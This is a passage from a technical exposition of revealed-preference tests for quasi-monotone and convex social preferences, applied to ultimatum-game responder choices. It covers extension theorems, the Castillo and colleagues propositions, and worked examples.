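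In step 4, a program that checks only the strict part of R can miss contradictions when a menu is repeated. Suppose Ben takes (5, 5) over (8, 2) on Monday and (8, 2) over (5, 5) on Tuesday. R then contains both comparisons, so neither belongs to its strict part, and the program would treat Ben as indifferent. Going through the list of choices avoids this error.

### Cyclical consistency

Nishimura and colleagues state a general condition, cyclical consistency, for menus of any size and any dominance order that is reflexive and transitive. Arrange some menus in a circle and take one chosen option from each, so that each option either appears on the next menu or is dominated by something there. Cyclical consistency then requires that nothing on the next menu strictly dominates the option chosen from the menu before it. Ben's choices violate this condition twice, because (6, 6) on one menu strictly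 dominates (5, 5), which he chose from the other, and (8, 2) likewise strictly dominates (7, 2).

Their procedure checks this with a smaller graph whose only nodes are the chosen options. An arrow runs from x to y if the person chose x from a menu that contains y or something that dominates y. Ben's graph then has two nodes. One arrow runs from (5, 5) to (7, 2), because he refused (8, 2), and the other runs back, because he refused (6, 6). With q chosen options, drawing the arrows takes at most q(q − 1) checks. A preliminary step catches anyone who chose an option strictly dominated by another on the same menu, such as (5, 5) over (6, 6). Dziewulski and colleagues restate the condition as a version of GARP whose revealed relation includes the dominance comparisons.

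Nishimura and colleagues also use the closure to state cyclical consistency, which requires that y not strictly dominate x whenever x T y. This condition rules out reversals of D, while step 4 above rules out reversals of choices. Ben's record contains both kinds. The two conditions give different results if someone chooses (5, 5) over (8, 2), (8, 2) over (6, 3) and (6, 3) over (5, 5). D ranks none of these three allocations against another, so the record is cyclically consistent, but it fails on the strict reading of choices.

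For that reading, Nishimura and colleagues have a stronger condition, adapted from Richter's congruence axiom. It keeps the ban on reversing D and adds that if T ranks an option on a menu at least as high as a chosen one, the person must have chosen that option too. When each menu has two options and the person picks one, this addition is exactly step 4, and it implies the ban on reversing D. So if no menu is repeated, the test for quasi-monotone preferences is their congruence condition applied to D. With repeated menus the two can differ, because they record a single set of chosen options for each menu. Ben's opposite answers on Monday and Tuesday would both go into that set and count as a tie.

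## When a complete rationalising preference exists

If a record passes the test, an observer can list its options in order, with every chosen option ahead of the one refused. But a complete preference has to rank every pair of allocations, including those that nobody offered. The following theorem gives the conditions under which such a preference exists.

**Theorem.** Let T be the transitive closure of R ∪ D. A complete, transitive and quasi-monotone preference that ranks every chosen option strictly above the refused one exists if and only if no x was chosen over a y with y T x.

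In other words, T must extend R, so it never reverses a revealed strict choice. The "only if" half has a short proof.

*Proof of necessity.* Suppose such a preference exists. It contains R and D and is transitive, so it contains every comparison that follows from a chain of them, which means all of T. If the person chose x over y and y T x, the preference would have y ⪰ x. But it has x ≻ y, which excludes y ⪰ x. ∎

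This proof doesn't use completeness. A transitive and quasi-monotone relation that leaves some pairs unranked must meet the same condition, and when the condition holds, T is such a relation. The test therefore can't distinguish people who can compare every pair of options from people who can't. Ana could pass even if she had no view on how (8, 14) compares with (5, 10), because she only has to compare each offer with (0, 0). Demuynck's *Binary Extensions and Choice Theory* makes the general point that requiring a complete and transitive extension is no more restrictive than requiring a transitive one.

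### Finite records

For a finite record, a counting argument proves the "if" half. Each allocation z, offered or not, has a level v(z), the number of options y in the record for which z T y. The proof ranks all allocations by level.

- The ranking is complete and transitive because the levels are whole numbers.
- It is quasi-monotone. If z D w, then z T y whenever w T y, so v(z) is at least v(w).
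- It agrees with the choices. If the person chose x over y, the count for x includes everything in the count for y. It also includes x itself, since x D x. The count for y doesn't include x, because the record has no violation. So v(x) is greater than v(y). ∎

Options that T ranks in both directions have the same level, so the levels order groups of mutually connected options. With D, each group has only one member if the record passes, but the proof also works for dominance orders that tie different options.

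Ana's record without her rejection of (10, 14) has five options. The table gives their levels, and those of two allocations outside this record.

| Allocation | Recorded options that T ranks at or below it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| (18, 18) | All five | 5 |
| (10, 14), not in the record | (8, 14), (5, 10), (0, 0), (6, 30) | 4 |
| (8, 14) | (8, 14), (0, 0), (6, 30) | 3 |
| (5, 10) | (5, 10), (0, 0), (6, 30) | 3 |
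| (0, 0) | (0, 0), (6, 30) | 2 |
| (6, 30) | (6, 30) | 1 |
| (4, 9), not in the record | None | 0 |

Someone with this preference accepts every offer above level 2 and rejects every offer below it, which matches Ana's four answers.

### Infinite records and Zorn's lemma

Counting fails if the record is infinite. For instance, if a responder announced a rule covering every division of 20 dollars, down to any fraction of a cent, some of the counts would be infinite.

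The proof for this case uses a version of Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that allows ties. By this theorem, every reflexive and transitive relation has a complete and transitive extension. T is reflexive and transitive, so it has such an extension, ⪰, which contains D because T does. If the person chose x over y, then x T y holds and y T x doesn't, so T ranks x strictly above y. An extension preserves strict comparisons, so ⪰ also ranks x strictly above y. Therefore ⪰ is the required preference.

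Szpilrajn's theorem itself has a proof in two steps. The first step adds a single missing comparison. Let S be a reflexive and transitive relation that doesn't rank a against b. Put a above b, and add everything that follows from this, namely p above q whenever p S a and b S q. The enlarged relation is still transitive, and it reverses none of S's strict comparisons. To see why, suppose that S ranks p strictly above q and that the addition puts q above p. Then q S a and b S p, which gives the chain

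b S p S q S a.

It follows that b S a, but S was supposed to leave a and b unranked.

The second step repeats the first until no unranked pair is left. On a finite set this eventually stops. On an infinite set, unranked pairs may remain even after infinitely many additions, so this step needs Zorn's lemma, applied to the collection of all reflexive and transitive extensions of T. A chain in this collection is a family of extensions in which, of any two, one contains the other. By Zorn's lemma, if every chain has an upper bound in the collection (a member that contains everything in the chain), then the collection has a maximal member, one that no other member contains.

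The union of a chain is such an upper bound:

- It is transitive, because any two comparisons in the union already occur together in some member of the chain.
- It extends T, because a comparison that reversed one of T's strict comparisons would have to occur in some member, and no member contains one.

So there is a maximal extension. It must be complete, since otherwise the first step would produce a larger one. ∎

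Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, also use Zorn's lemma to prove the theorem. They note that the lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one element from each. According to Nishimura and colleagues, every proof of Szpilrajn's theorem needs some form of this axiom. The argument therefore shows that a preference exists without giving a way to compute it, although the levels provide a way when the record is finite.

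### From Szpilrajn to Demuynck

Szpilrajn showed, for relations without ties, that any transitive relation that never ranks two options both ways can be extended to a complete relation with the same properties. Kenneth Arrow stated the version with ties in 1951 without a proof, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968, as Bossert and Suzumura recount.

In 1966, Richter applied Szpilrajn's theorem to choice data, using it to complete the transitive closure of the revealed relation. The completed relation explains the choices exactly when they satisfy his congruence axiom. In Demuynck's wording, the axiom requires that if a chain of choices reveals a to be at least as good as b, then no choice reveals b to be strictly better than a. Richter's result requires only that the preference be complete and transitive.

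In 1976 Suzumura proved that a relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if no cycle in it contains a strict comparison, a condition he called consistency. The relation itself need not be transitive, which matters here because R ∪ D usually isn't. In Ben's record, R ∪ D ranks (5, 5) above (8, 2) and (8, 2) above (7, 2), but not (5, 5) above (7, 2).

Consistency is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity, which forbids only cycles made up entirely of strict comparisons. The drinker who can't tell neighbouring cups of coffee apart but prefers the first cup to the last violates consistency, because the ties and the strict preference form a cycle, but satisfies acyclicity, because only one comparison in that cycle is strict.

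Bossert and Suzumura argue that Suzumura's consistency condition is exactly what a person needs to avoid being a money pump. A person with an inconsistent cycle can be led around it, swapping evenly at the weak steps and paying at a strict one, and so return to the starting option with less money. They also prove that a reflexive, complete and consistent relation must be transitive. If x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, consistency rules out z ≻ x, so completeness requires x ⪰ z.

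However, applying Suzumura's condition directly to R ∪ D would miss some violations. Suppose Ana rejects (10, 10). R then ranks (0, 0) above (10, 10), while D ranks (10, 10) above (0, 0). Together, these comparisons look like a tie, so the combined relation is consistent and its complete extension makes Ana indifferent between the two allocations. But on the strict reading, her rejection means she strictly prefers (0, 0). The theorem therefore requires that T reverse no comparison in R, instead of relying on the strict part of R ∪ D.

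*A general extension result with applications to convexity, homotheticity and monotonicity* (Demuynck, 2009) generalises Suzumura's theorem by replacing the transitive closure with other functions. Such a function, F, adds to a relation the comparisons that the desired properties require. Under suitable conditions on F, a relation has a complete extension to which F adds nothing if and only if F never adds the reverse of a strict comparison in the original relation.

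Demuynck's dissertation spells out the conditions. F must keep every comparison it receives, give at least as many comparisons when it receives more, and add nothing when applied a second time. Two further conditions do the work of the two steps in the proof of Szpilrajn's theorem:

- If F has nothing to add to a relation that still leaves pairs unranked, there must be a way to add some of the missing comparisons without F then reversing a strict one.
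- Every comparison that F adds must depend on only finitely many of the comparisons it received. If the union of a chain led to a reversal, those few comparisons would already occur together in one member of the chain.

The transitive closure meets all of these conditions. To obtain monotone preferences, Demuynck first adds every comparison in which one bundle contains at least as much of each good as another, and then applies F to the result. Castillo and colleagues' version of the theorem builds on this work, with D as the dominance order.

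### Why quasi-monotonicity is easy to impose

A preference is quasi-monotone exactly when it contains D, a list of comparisons that does not depend on the person's choices. Extending a relation only adds comparisons, so once the relation contains D, every extension does too, including the final complete one. Convexity is harder to impose because each new comparison can require others.

The proof also uses very little about D, so the theorem still holds if an observer substitutes another dominance order, such as one with a narrower wedge. The observer would still have to defend the assumption.

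Strict quasi-monotonicity also requires the preference to keep D's comparisons between different allocations strict. Demuynck shows that strict versions of monotonicity need a second condition. For D, this condition is that y T x must fail whenever x D y and the two allocations differ. If every choice counts as strict, the condition adds nothing, because any cycle that reverses a comparison in D contains a choice and is already a violation. Every complete extension of T is then strictly quasi-monotone.

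The ranking by levels is not, because it can tie allocations that D ranks. It puts (4, 9) and (3, 9) both at level 0, although (4, 9) D (3, 9). Adding a small term breaks such ties:

u(own, other) = v(own, other) + own/(1 + own).

The added fraction is always less than 1, so it never outweighs a difference in levels. It also rises with the chooser's own payoff, which is higher whenever D ranks one allocation above another. So u represents a strictly quasi-monotone preference that fits the record.

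The second condition matters if people can report ties. Suppose Ana says that (10, 14) and (8, 14) are equally good. Her answer reveals no strict preference for T to reverse. Total indifference is quasi-monotone and fits her answer, but no strictly quasi-monotone preference fits it.

### When a continuous utility function exists

The function u has jumps. For Ana, u is about 3.83 at (5, 10) but only about 0.83 at (4.99, 10), because (4.99, 10) doesn't dominate any option in her record. A continuous utility function has no jumps, and it also helps an observer predict choices from large menus. It always has a maximum on a compact menu, such as a budget line with its end points, so the prediction always exists.

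Nishimura and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choices have a continuous utility function whenever they pass a test of this kind. Their result for strict choices requires three things:

- The space of options must be a locally compact and separable metric space. The set of all pairs of non-negative payoffs is one.
- The dominance order must be closed, meaning that it survives limits. If xₙ D yₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to x and y, then x D y must hold. D has this property because weak inequalities define it.
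- There must be finitely many menus, and each must be compact. A menu of two allocations always is.

Every finite record that passes the test therefore has a continuous utility function that gives a higher value to each chosen option than to the refused one, and to any allocation that D ranks above a different one than to that other allocation. This holds even if menus repeat, because a record that passes shows the same choice each time.

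The proof replaces Szpilrajn's theorem with a 1983 theorem by Vladimir Levin. Under Levin's theorem, every closed, reflexive and transitive relation on a space of this kind has an extension with a continuous utility function. To use it, Nishimura and colleagues have to show that T is closed, and they need a finite record to do so. With m different choices, a chain never needs more than m revealed steps, so T is a union of finitely many closed relations and is therefore closed.

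Another way to get a complete preference is to extend the levels of the recorded options to all allocations. *Extension of Monotonic Functions and Representation of Preferences* shows that, on spaces such as the set of allocations, if a function on a compact set is continuous and strictly monotonic for a dominance relation, it extends to the whole space and keeps both properties. A finite set of options is compact, and any function on it is continuous. In a record that passes, the levels also rise strictly with D. Ana's levels of 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1 are therefore values of some continuous utility function on all allocations.

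An infinite record can pass the test without having a continuous utility function. Suppose a responder accepts an offer (a, 10) if a is greater than 5 and rejects it otherwise. No rejected offer dominates an accepted one or gives the responder at least as much as the other person, so there is no violation and a rationalising preference exists. But a continuous utility function would have to assign (5, 10) at least as much utility as (0, 0), because offers arbitrarily close to (5, 10) are worth more than (0, 0). The responder rejects (5, 10), which on the strict reading means it is worth less than (0, 0). This can't happen with finitely many answers, since there is a gap between the highest rejected amount and the lowest accepted one.

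Nishimura and colleagues show that an infinite record can still have a continuous utility function if T is closed. In the example, T isn't closed because it ranks (a, 10) above (0, 0) for every a greater than 5, but not for the limit, a = 5.

Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Upper Semicontinuous Extensions of Binary Relations*, show that Suzumura's consistency doesn't guarantee an extension with even a weaker form of continuity. A relation is upper semicontinuous if any option strictly worse than x stays strictly worse after a small enough change. Their example uses the numbers between 0 and 4. It ranks 1 strictly above every other number below 3, ties 1 with every number above 3, and ties 2 with 3, but doesn't compare 1 with 3. This relation is consistent and upper semicontinuous. Because 1 ≻ 2 ∼ 3, any complete and transitive extension must put 3 strictly below 1. The numbers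 just above 3 remain tied with 1, so an arbitrarily small increase from 3 gives a number that is no longer worse than 1, and no extension is upper semicontinuous. Jean-Yves Jaffray had proved in 1975 that this can't happen if the original relation is transitive.

### Many preferences fit the same record

The theorem guarantees that at least one preference exists, but there is usually more than one. Ana's four consistent answers fit both the half-the-gap rule and a rule that subtracts 0.9 of the gap. (4, 9) is worth 1.5 to her under the first rule, so she accepts it, but −0.5 under the second, so she rejects it. She also rejects it under the ranking by levels.

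This freedom arises in the first step of the proof of Szpilrajn's theorem. If T doesn't rank a against b, that step can put either one on top, so one rationalising preference has a above b and another has b above a. The complete extensions of T therefore all share only the comparisons already in T. *Domain Closedness Conditions and Rational Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2005) attributes to David Donaldson and John Weymark (1998) the general result that every reflexive and transitive relation is the intersection of a collection of complete and transitive relations.

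A finite record never determines a unique preference over all allocations. If two allocations both give the other person more than any recorded option does, no recorded option dominates either of them. No chain through the record can then lead to them, so T ranks them against each other only if D does. In Ana's record, the stranger never gets more than 30 dollars. Her answers therefore can't determine whether she prefers (6, 40) or (7, 42), which D doesn't rank because the second gives her 1 dollar more and the stranger 2 dollars more.

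## Testing accept-or-reject choices

A responder always chooses between an offer and (0, 0). Castillo and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that, for such choices, the closure and the search for cycles reduce to comparing offers in pairs.

### The acceptance and rejection regions

Let (a, b) be any offer, with the responder's payoff first, and let (aₜ, bₜ) be offer number t in the record. The proposition uses three regions:

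- A contains the offers that give the responder at least as much as the proposer: a ≥ b.
- Aᵗ, the acceptance region of offer t, contains the offers with b ≥ bₜ and a − b ≥ aₜ − bₜ.
- Rᵗ, the rejection region of offer t, contains the offers with b ≤ bₜ and a − b ≤ aₜ − bₜ.

D ranks everything in A above (0, 0), everything in Aᵗ above offer t, and offer t above everything in Rᵗ. A is D's 45-degree wedge with its corner at (0, 0), and Aᵗ is the same wedge with its corner at offer t. Rᵗ is Aᵗ rotated 180 degrees around offer t, without the part where payoffs would be negative. For the offer (12, 36), Rᵗ is the triangle with corners at (12, 36), (0, 36) and (0, 24).

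**Proposition 2.** A complete, transitive and quasi-monotone preference fits a responder's answers if and only if no rejected offer lies in A or in the acceptance region of an accepted offer.

*Proof of necessity.* Suppose such a preference exists and the responder rejected z, so (0, 0) ≻ z. If z were in A, quasi-monotonicity would give z ⪰ (0, 0), a contradiction. If z were in the acceptance region of an accepted offer w, it would give z ⪰ w. Since w ≻ (0, 0), the responder would then have to prefer z to (0, 0), again a contradiction. ∎

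A single rejection in A makes a record fail the test, while the other kind of conflict requires two answers. The rejection regions add no further condition, because a rejected offer lies in the acceptance region of an accepted one exactly when the accepted offer lies in the rejection region of the rejected one.

### Why comparing pairs is enough

The general theorem implies that a record fails only if a chain of comparisons leads from a refused option to the option chosen over it. One of those two options is always (0, 0), so the chain starts or ends there.

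Suppose first that the responder rejected z, and that a chain leads from z to (0, 0). Cut the chain off where it first reaches (0, 0). Every revealed comparison involves (0, 0), so all the steps before the last one are D steps, and they merge into a single step from z to some offer w. (If there are none, w is z itself.) The last step, from w to (0, 0), can be of two kinds:

- If it is a D step, it merges with the others to give z D (0, 0), so z is in A.
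- If it is a revealed step, the responder accepted w, and z is in the acceptance region of w.

Now suppose that the responder accepted x, and that a chain leads from (0, 0) to x. The step after the chain's last occurrence of (0, 0) can't be a D step, because no offer gives anyone a negative amount. It must therefore lead to a rejected offer w, and the remaining steps merge into w D x. So w is again a rejected offer in the acceptance region of an accepted one.

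In both cases the shortest chain has at most three elements: a rejected offer, an accepted offer and (0, 0). Castillo and colleagues state this bound for every comparison in the closure, but it holds only for chains that start or end at (0, 0). Suppose a responder accepts (20, 40) and rejects (10, 50). The closure then ranks (21, 40) above (9, 49), two allocations that nobody offered, and the shortest chain between them has five elements:

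(21, 40) ⪰ (20, 40) ≻ (0, 0) ≻ (10, 50) ⪰ (9, 49)

Their proof is unaffected, because it uses the bound only for chains with (0, 0) at one end.

An observer therefore has to compare each rejected offer with (0, 0) and with each accepted offer. With 117 answers, this takes at most 59 × 59 = 3,481 comparisons.

### An example with eight offers

After their experiment, Castillo and colleagues asked the subjects how likely a responder was to reject various offers. Suppose a responder called Dan answers eight of those offers, from three different games, as follows.

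| Proposer's starting sum | Cost to the proposer of giving Dan 1 dollar | Dan accepts | Dan rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dollars | 5 dollars | (4, 40), (7, 25) | (1, 55) |
| 60 dollars | 1 dollar | (20, 40) | (1, 59), (10, 50) |
| 72 dollars | 3 dollars | (18, 18) | (12, 36) |

Dan refuses 12 dollars in one game and takes 7 in another, but these choices don't conflict. Moving from (7, 25) to (12, 36) gives him 5 dollars more and the proposer 11 dollars more, so D doesn't rank the two offers. He also takes 4 dollars when the proposer gets 40. Moving from (4, 40) to (12, 36) takes 4 dollars from the proposer, so D doesn't rank those offers either.

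Sorting the offers makes the whole check quick. The list starts with (0, 0), which counts as accepted, and continues in increasing order of the proposer's payoff, with accepted offers first in any tie. The check then goes down the list and tracks the lowest lead (the responder's payoff minus the proposer's) among the accepted offers so far. A rejected offer causes a conflict exactly when its lead is at least that high, because some accepted offer then gives the proposer no more than the rejected offer does and has no higher a lead.

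| Option | Dan's lead | Answer | Lowest accepted lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | Counts as accepted | 0 |
| (18, 18) | 0 | Accept | 0 |
| (7, 25) | −18 | Accept | −18 |
| (12, 36) | −24 | Reject | −18 |
| (4, 40) | −36 | Accept | −36 |
| (20, 40) | −20 | Accept | −36 |
| (10, 50) | −40 | Reject | −36 |
| (1, 55) | −54 | Reject | −36 |
| (1, 59) | −58 | Reject | −36 |

The lead of each rejected offer is below the number in the last column, so Dan passes.

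If he rejected (20, 40) instead, its lead of −20 would be above −36, and he would fail. The conflict is with (4, 40), since moving from there to (20, 40) gives Dan 16 dollars and costs the proposer nothing:

(20, 40) ⪰ (4, 40) ≻ (0, 0) ≻ (20, 40)

This is the only conflict. The offer (20, 40) gives Dan 13 dollars more and the proposer 15 more than (7, 25) does. Compared with (18, 18), it gives Dan 2 dollars more and the proposer 22 more. Dan could remove the conflict by reversing his decision on either (20, 40) or (4, 40), but the record doesn't show which decision was the mistake.

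D ranks only three pairs among these nine options. It puts (18, 18) above (0, 0), and (20, 40) above both (4, 40) and (12, 36). Dan must therefore accept (18, 18), and he must accept (20, 40) if he accepts either of the two offers below it. D places no other restrictions on his answers, so 80 of the 256 possible patterns pass.

Some of these patterns don't fit familiar models of fairness. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, Dan accepts (4, 40) only if 4 − 36α is not negative, so α must be at most 1/9. He rejects (12, 36) only if α is at least 1/2. No value of α fits both choices, although some other quasi-monotone preference does.

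### A utility function with three levels

The "if" half of Proposition 2 also has a direct proof, which constructs a preference without using the general theorem. Give every allocation z one of three utility levels:

- u(z) = 2 if z is in the acceptance region of some accepted offer.
- u(z) = 1 if z is not at level 2 but D ranks it at or above (0, 0).
- u(z) = 0 otherwise.

*Proof of sufficiency.* Suppose that no rejected offer lies in A or in the acceptance region of an accepted offer.

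- The preference that u represents is complete and transitive, because it compares numbers.
- It is quasi-monotone. Suppose z D w. If w is at level 2, D ranks w at or above some accepted offer, so it ranks z there too, and z is also at level 2. If w is at level 1, then z D (0, 0), so z is at level 1 or 2.
- It fits the answers. Accepted offers are at level 2. (0, 0) is at level 1, because it doesn't dominate any offer. Rejected offers are at level 0, because by assumption they belong to neither of the higher levels. ∎

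In Dan's case, the four offers he accepted are at level 2, (0, 0) is at level 1 and the four he rejected are at level 0. An equal split of 20 dollars, (10, 10), is at level 1, because it dominates (0, 0) but none of the offers he accepted. If Dan rejected (20, 40), the construction would still put that offer at level 2, because it dominates (4, 40). The function u would then no longer fit his answers.

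Fitting a record that contains both an acceptance and a rejection requires a utility function with at least three levels, since the accepted offer must be above (0, 0) and the rejected one below it. Quah and Tang use a similar three-level ranking to show that some comparisons fit a convex preference. In their example, the best options form a convex set, and so do the best and second-best options together. Here, the corresponding sets must contain everything that D ranks above any of their members.

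The construction also works for infinite records and doesn't need Zorn's lemma. For example, for the responder who accepts (a, 10) only if a is greater than 5, level 2 consists of the allocations with b ≥ 10 and a − b > −5.

The three levels are much coarser than a realistic preference. Dan would be indifferent between (4, 40) and (18, 18), and between (0, 0) and (10, 10). As with the ranking by levels, adding own/(1 + own) to u breaks these ties and makes the preference strictly quasi-monotone.

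### The same test as a classification problem

The test checks whether the label ever falls from "accept" to "reject" as offers rise in the order D. Data mining researchers study the same question under the name monotonic classification. *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of predicting bankruptcy, where a company that does at least as well as another on every financial indicator shouldn't get a worse overall rating.

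*Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) defines the problem for points that have several coordinates and a label of 1 or −1. One point dominates a different point if it is at least as high in every coordinate. A classifier, which assigns a label to every possible point, is monotone if it never gives a dominating point a lower label. A labelled set of points is monotone if some monotone classifier gets every label right.

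The responder test fits this definition after a change of coordinates:

1. Plot each offer at the point (own − other, other). D then ranks one offer above another exactly when both coordinates are at least as high.
2. Label accepted offers 1 and rejected offers −1.
3. Add (0, 0) with the label 1.

The responder passes exactly when this set is monotone. Without the third step, a responder who rejected every offer would pass, because a classifier that always outputs −1 is monotone. Adding (0, 0) rules out rejections of offers in A.

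Tao also points out that a set can be monotone even if no linear classifier (a straight line separating the labels) gets every label right. Dan's answers are an example. The point (12, 36) is a weighted average of (4, 40), (20, 40) and (0, 0), with weights of 0.375, 0.525 and 0.1. Any line with those three points on its accepting side also has (12, 36) on that side, but Dan rejected (12, 36).

A monotone classifier only separates the offers Dan accepts from those he rejects, while a preference must also rank (0, 0) between them. Three labels represent this ranking: 2 for accepted offers, 1 for (0, 0) and 0 for rejected offers. The utility u of an allocation is then the highest label among the recorded options that the allocation dominates or equals, or 0 if there are none.

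This is nearly the same as the Ordered Learning Model, a method from 1992 that Cano and colleagues describe. That model also gives a new point the highest label among the known points at or below it. If no known points are at or below it, the model uses a nearest-neighbour rule, whereas u ranks the allocation lowest.

### What the test allows within one game

In each of the three games, Dan rejects every offer below some cutoff and accepts every offer above it. Proposition 2 doesn't require a cutoff. Within a game, a higher payoff for the responder always means a lower one for the proposer, so D never ranks two offers from the same game. Two offers can therefore conflict only if they come from different games.

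For instance, Dan could swap his answers to (1, 55) and (4, 40). He would then take 1 dollar, refuse 4 and take 7 in the first game, and his record would still pass.

The only condition within a single game is that the responder accept every offer in A. This restricts the answers more in some games than in others. In the 24-dollar game with tripled transfers, only three of the 13 offers give the responder less than the proposer: (3, 23), (6, 22) and (12, 20). The responder must accept the other ten, so only 8 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers pass.

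Some people do refuse offers in A. *Why people reject advantageous offers* (Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang, 2008) reports an ultimatum game in China in which groups of three decided together and stated their answer to every possible offer. Of the responder groups, 53% stated non-monotonic strategies, and refusals of more than half the sum were common. In the filmed discussions, the main motive was social concern, but groups also mentioned moral reasons, not expecting such high offers, and a dislike of certain numbers. Individuals who decided alone and unobserved also refused high offers.

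Such a refusal is consistent with a stable preference, but not with a quasi-monotone one. Someone with Fehr and Schmidt's utility turns down (8, 2) if 8 − 6β is negative, so β must be greater than 4/3. Their model limits β to 1, but Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues suggest reconsidering such limits.

A similar test with a different order can allow these refusals. *Revealed social preferences* (Dolgopolov and Freer, 2018) tests responders for inequality aversion. Its order ranks one offer above another if the first gives the responder at least as much and is no more unequal. If inequality is the difference between the two payoffs, this order doesn't rank (8, 2) against (0, 0), so a responder may refuse (8, 2).

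Neither order is simply a weaker version of the other. Suppose that Ana accepts (8, 14), where the difference is 6 dollars:

- Under Dolgopolov and Freer's order, she must also accept (8, 10), which D doesn't rank against (8, 14).
- Under D, she must also accept (30, 14). Their order doesn't require this, because the difference grows to 16 dollars.

The printed condition compares accepted offers only with rejected ones and leaves out (0, 0), the outcome of rejecting. A responder who sees only the offer (10, 10) and rejects it would therefore pass. But (10, 10) gives the responder more than (0, 0) and is no more unequal, so an inequality-averse person would accept it. Giving (0, 0) its own label, between those of the rejected and accepted offers, makes this responder fail the test.

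## Requiring convexity or other properties as well

Under quasi-monotonicity, the observer adds a fixed list of comparisons to the person's choices. Many other properties that economists assume require a person who makes one comparison to make certain others too, so the comparisons the observer must add depend on the choices.

### Convexity for responders

A preference is convex if, whenever x ⪰ z and y ⪰ z, every weighted average of x and y is also at least as good as z. For example, the equal-weight average of (4, 40) and (20, 40) is (12, 40). Both people would receive these amounts for certain, so convexity here concerns how the chooser likes money to be divided, not risk.

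If a responder accepts an offer, convexity makes every scaled-down copy of it at least as good as (0, 0), because each copy is an average of the offer and (0, 0). Dan accepted (4, 40), so (3.6, 36) must be at least as good for him as (0, 0). The offer (12, 36) gives him 8.4 dollars more than (3.6, 36) and the proposer the same, so it must be at least as good as (0, 0) too. Dan rejected it, so although his answers fit a quasi-monotone preference, they fit none that is also convex.

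Castillo and colleagues therefore enlarge the acceptance region of each accepted offer (aₜ, bₜ) by adding every offer (a, b) with b ≤ bₜ and a·bₜ ≥ b·aₜ. Such an offer gives the proposer no more than offer t does and the responder at least as large a share. A convex responder must then follow a cutoff within each game, because any offer from the same game that gives the responder more than an accepted one gives the proposer less, and so lies in the enlarged region.

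Checking rejected offers against each enlarged region separately isn't enough. Suppose Eva accepts (2, 10) and (12, 30) but rejects (7, 20).

- The region of (2, 10) doesn't contain (7, 20), because moving from the first to the second gives Eva 5 dollars more and the proposer 10 more.
- The region of (12, 30) doesn't contain it either, because Eva gets 40% of what the proposer gets in (12, 30) and only 35% in (7, 20).

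Yet (7, 20) is the midpoint of the two offers she accepted, so convexity requires it to be at least as good as nothing. The test has to include averages of points from different regions, which make up the convex hull.

**Proposition 3.** A responder's answers fit a complete, transitive, quasi-monotone and convex preference if and only if no rejected offer lies in the convex hull of A and the enlarged acceptance regions of all accepted offers.

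An offer lies in this hull exactly when, under D, it ranks at or above some weighted average of (0, 0) and the accepted offers. This gives a quick check on a graph with the proposer's payoff on the horizontal axis and the responder's lead on the vertical axis. The ordinary test requires each rejected offer to lie below the descending staircase formed by the lowest accepted lead so far. For the convex test, each must lie below the highest convex curve that fits under that staircase.

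Dan's curve runs straight from (0, 0) to the point for (4, 40), where his lead is −36, and is flat after that. When the proposer gets 36 dollars, the staircase is at −18 and the curve is at −32.4. Dan's lead in (12, 36) is −24, which is between the two, so this offer passes the first test and fails the second.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula always gives a convex preference, so Ana's four consistent answers pass the convexity test. The share-based version of Ockenfels and Bolton's model can break convexity, because shrinking an unequal offer reduces the money but leaves the shares unchanged. A person who refuses small unequal offers but accepts large ones can have a stable preference and still fail the test, as 52 of the 83 subjects in the experiment did.

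### The general test for convexity

In other records, convexity can create contradictions that no chain of comparisons shows. Suppose Ben takes each of (10, 2) and (2, 10) over (6, 6). D ranks none of these allocations against another, so he passes the ordinary test. But (6, 6) is the midpoint of the other two, so convexity makes it at least as good as the worse of them, but Ben strictly prefers both to (6, 6).

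Quah and Tang turn this reasoning into a test for any record. They describe what the observer knows with an order pair, a list W of weak comparisons and a list S of strict ones. In the test for quasi-monotone preferences, W is D and S contains the choices.

Suppose that a convex preference fits the order pair, and let x be a worst option by that preference in any finite set M. Every average of options in M is at least as good as x, and so is every option that W ranks above such an average. Averages of these further options are also at least as good as x, and so on. Let Π(M) be the set of all options reached this way. Then x can't be strictly better than any option in Π(M).

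The observer doesn't know which option is worst, but it must be possible for at least one to be. The order pair satisfies the separating property on M if M contains an option that S ranks above nothing in Π(M). Quah and Tang prove that a convex preference fits the order pair if and only if the separating property holds on every finite M. It is enough to check sets of options that the person chose at least once, since here those are the options that S ranks above something.

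With 50 such options there are still over 10¹⁵ sets, but an elimination algorithm avoids checking most of them. Each round is simpler here because D satisfies independence, which means that averaging each of two allocations with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes how D ranks the two. As a result, the process that builds Π(M) stops after one step. The test runs as follows.

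1. Let M contain every option that the person ever chose.
2. For each x in M, look at the options refused in favour of x. If D ranks none of them at or above a weighted average of options in M, mark x for removal.
3. Remove all the marked options together. If M is now empty, the record passes. If step 2 marked nothing, it fails. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the smaller M.

Each round that doesn't end the test removes at least one option, so 50 chosen options need at most 50 rounds. Ben's record fails in the first round. M contains (10, 2) and (2, 10), and their average is (6, 6), which Ben refused, so the test can remove neither option.

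When a record passes, the rounds define a preference. For round k, let Kₖ be the set of allocations that D ranks at or above some average of the options in M at that round. Each of these sets is convex and lies inside the one before. The preference ranks every allocation by the number of these sets that contain it.

- The ranking is convex, because the allocations at or above any level form one of these sets or the whole space.
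- It is quasi-monotone, because each set contains everything that D ranks above any of its members.
- It fits the choices. If the person chose x over y and x left M in round k, then Kₖ contains x but not y.

### A direct proof of Proposition 3

For a responder who has rejected an offer, the algorithm starts with (0, 0) and the accepted offers in M, so K₁ is the convex hull in Proposition 3. The first round can't remove an accepted offer, because (0, 0), the option the responder refused for it, is also in M. It removes (0, 0) exactly when no rejected offer lies in K₁. If so, the second round removes all the accepted offers, since (0, 0) doesn't dominate any average of them. The record therefore passes exactly when the condition in Proposition 3 holds, and the resulting preference puts accepted offers at level 2, (0, 0) at level 1 and rejected offers at level 0.

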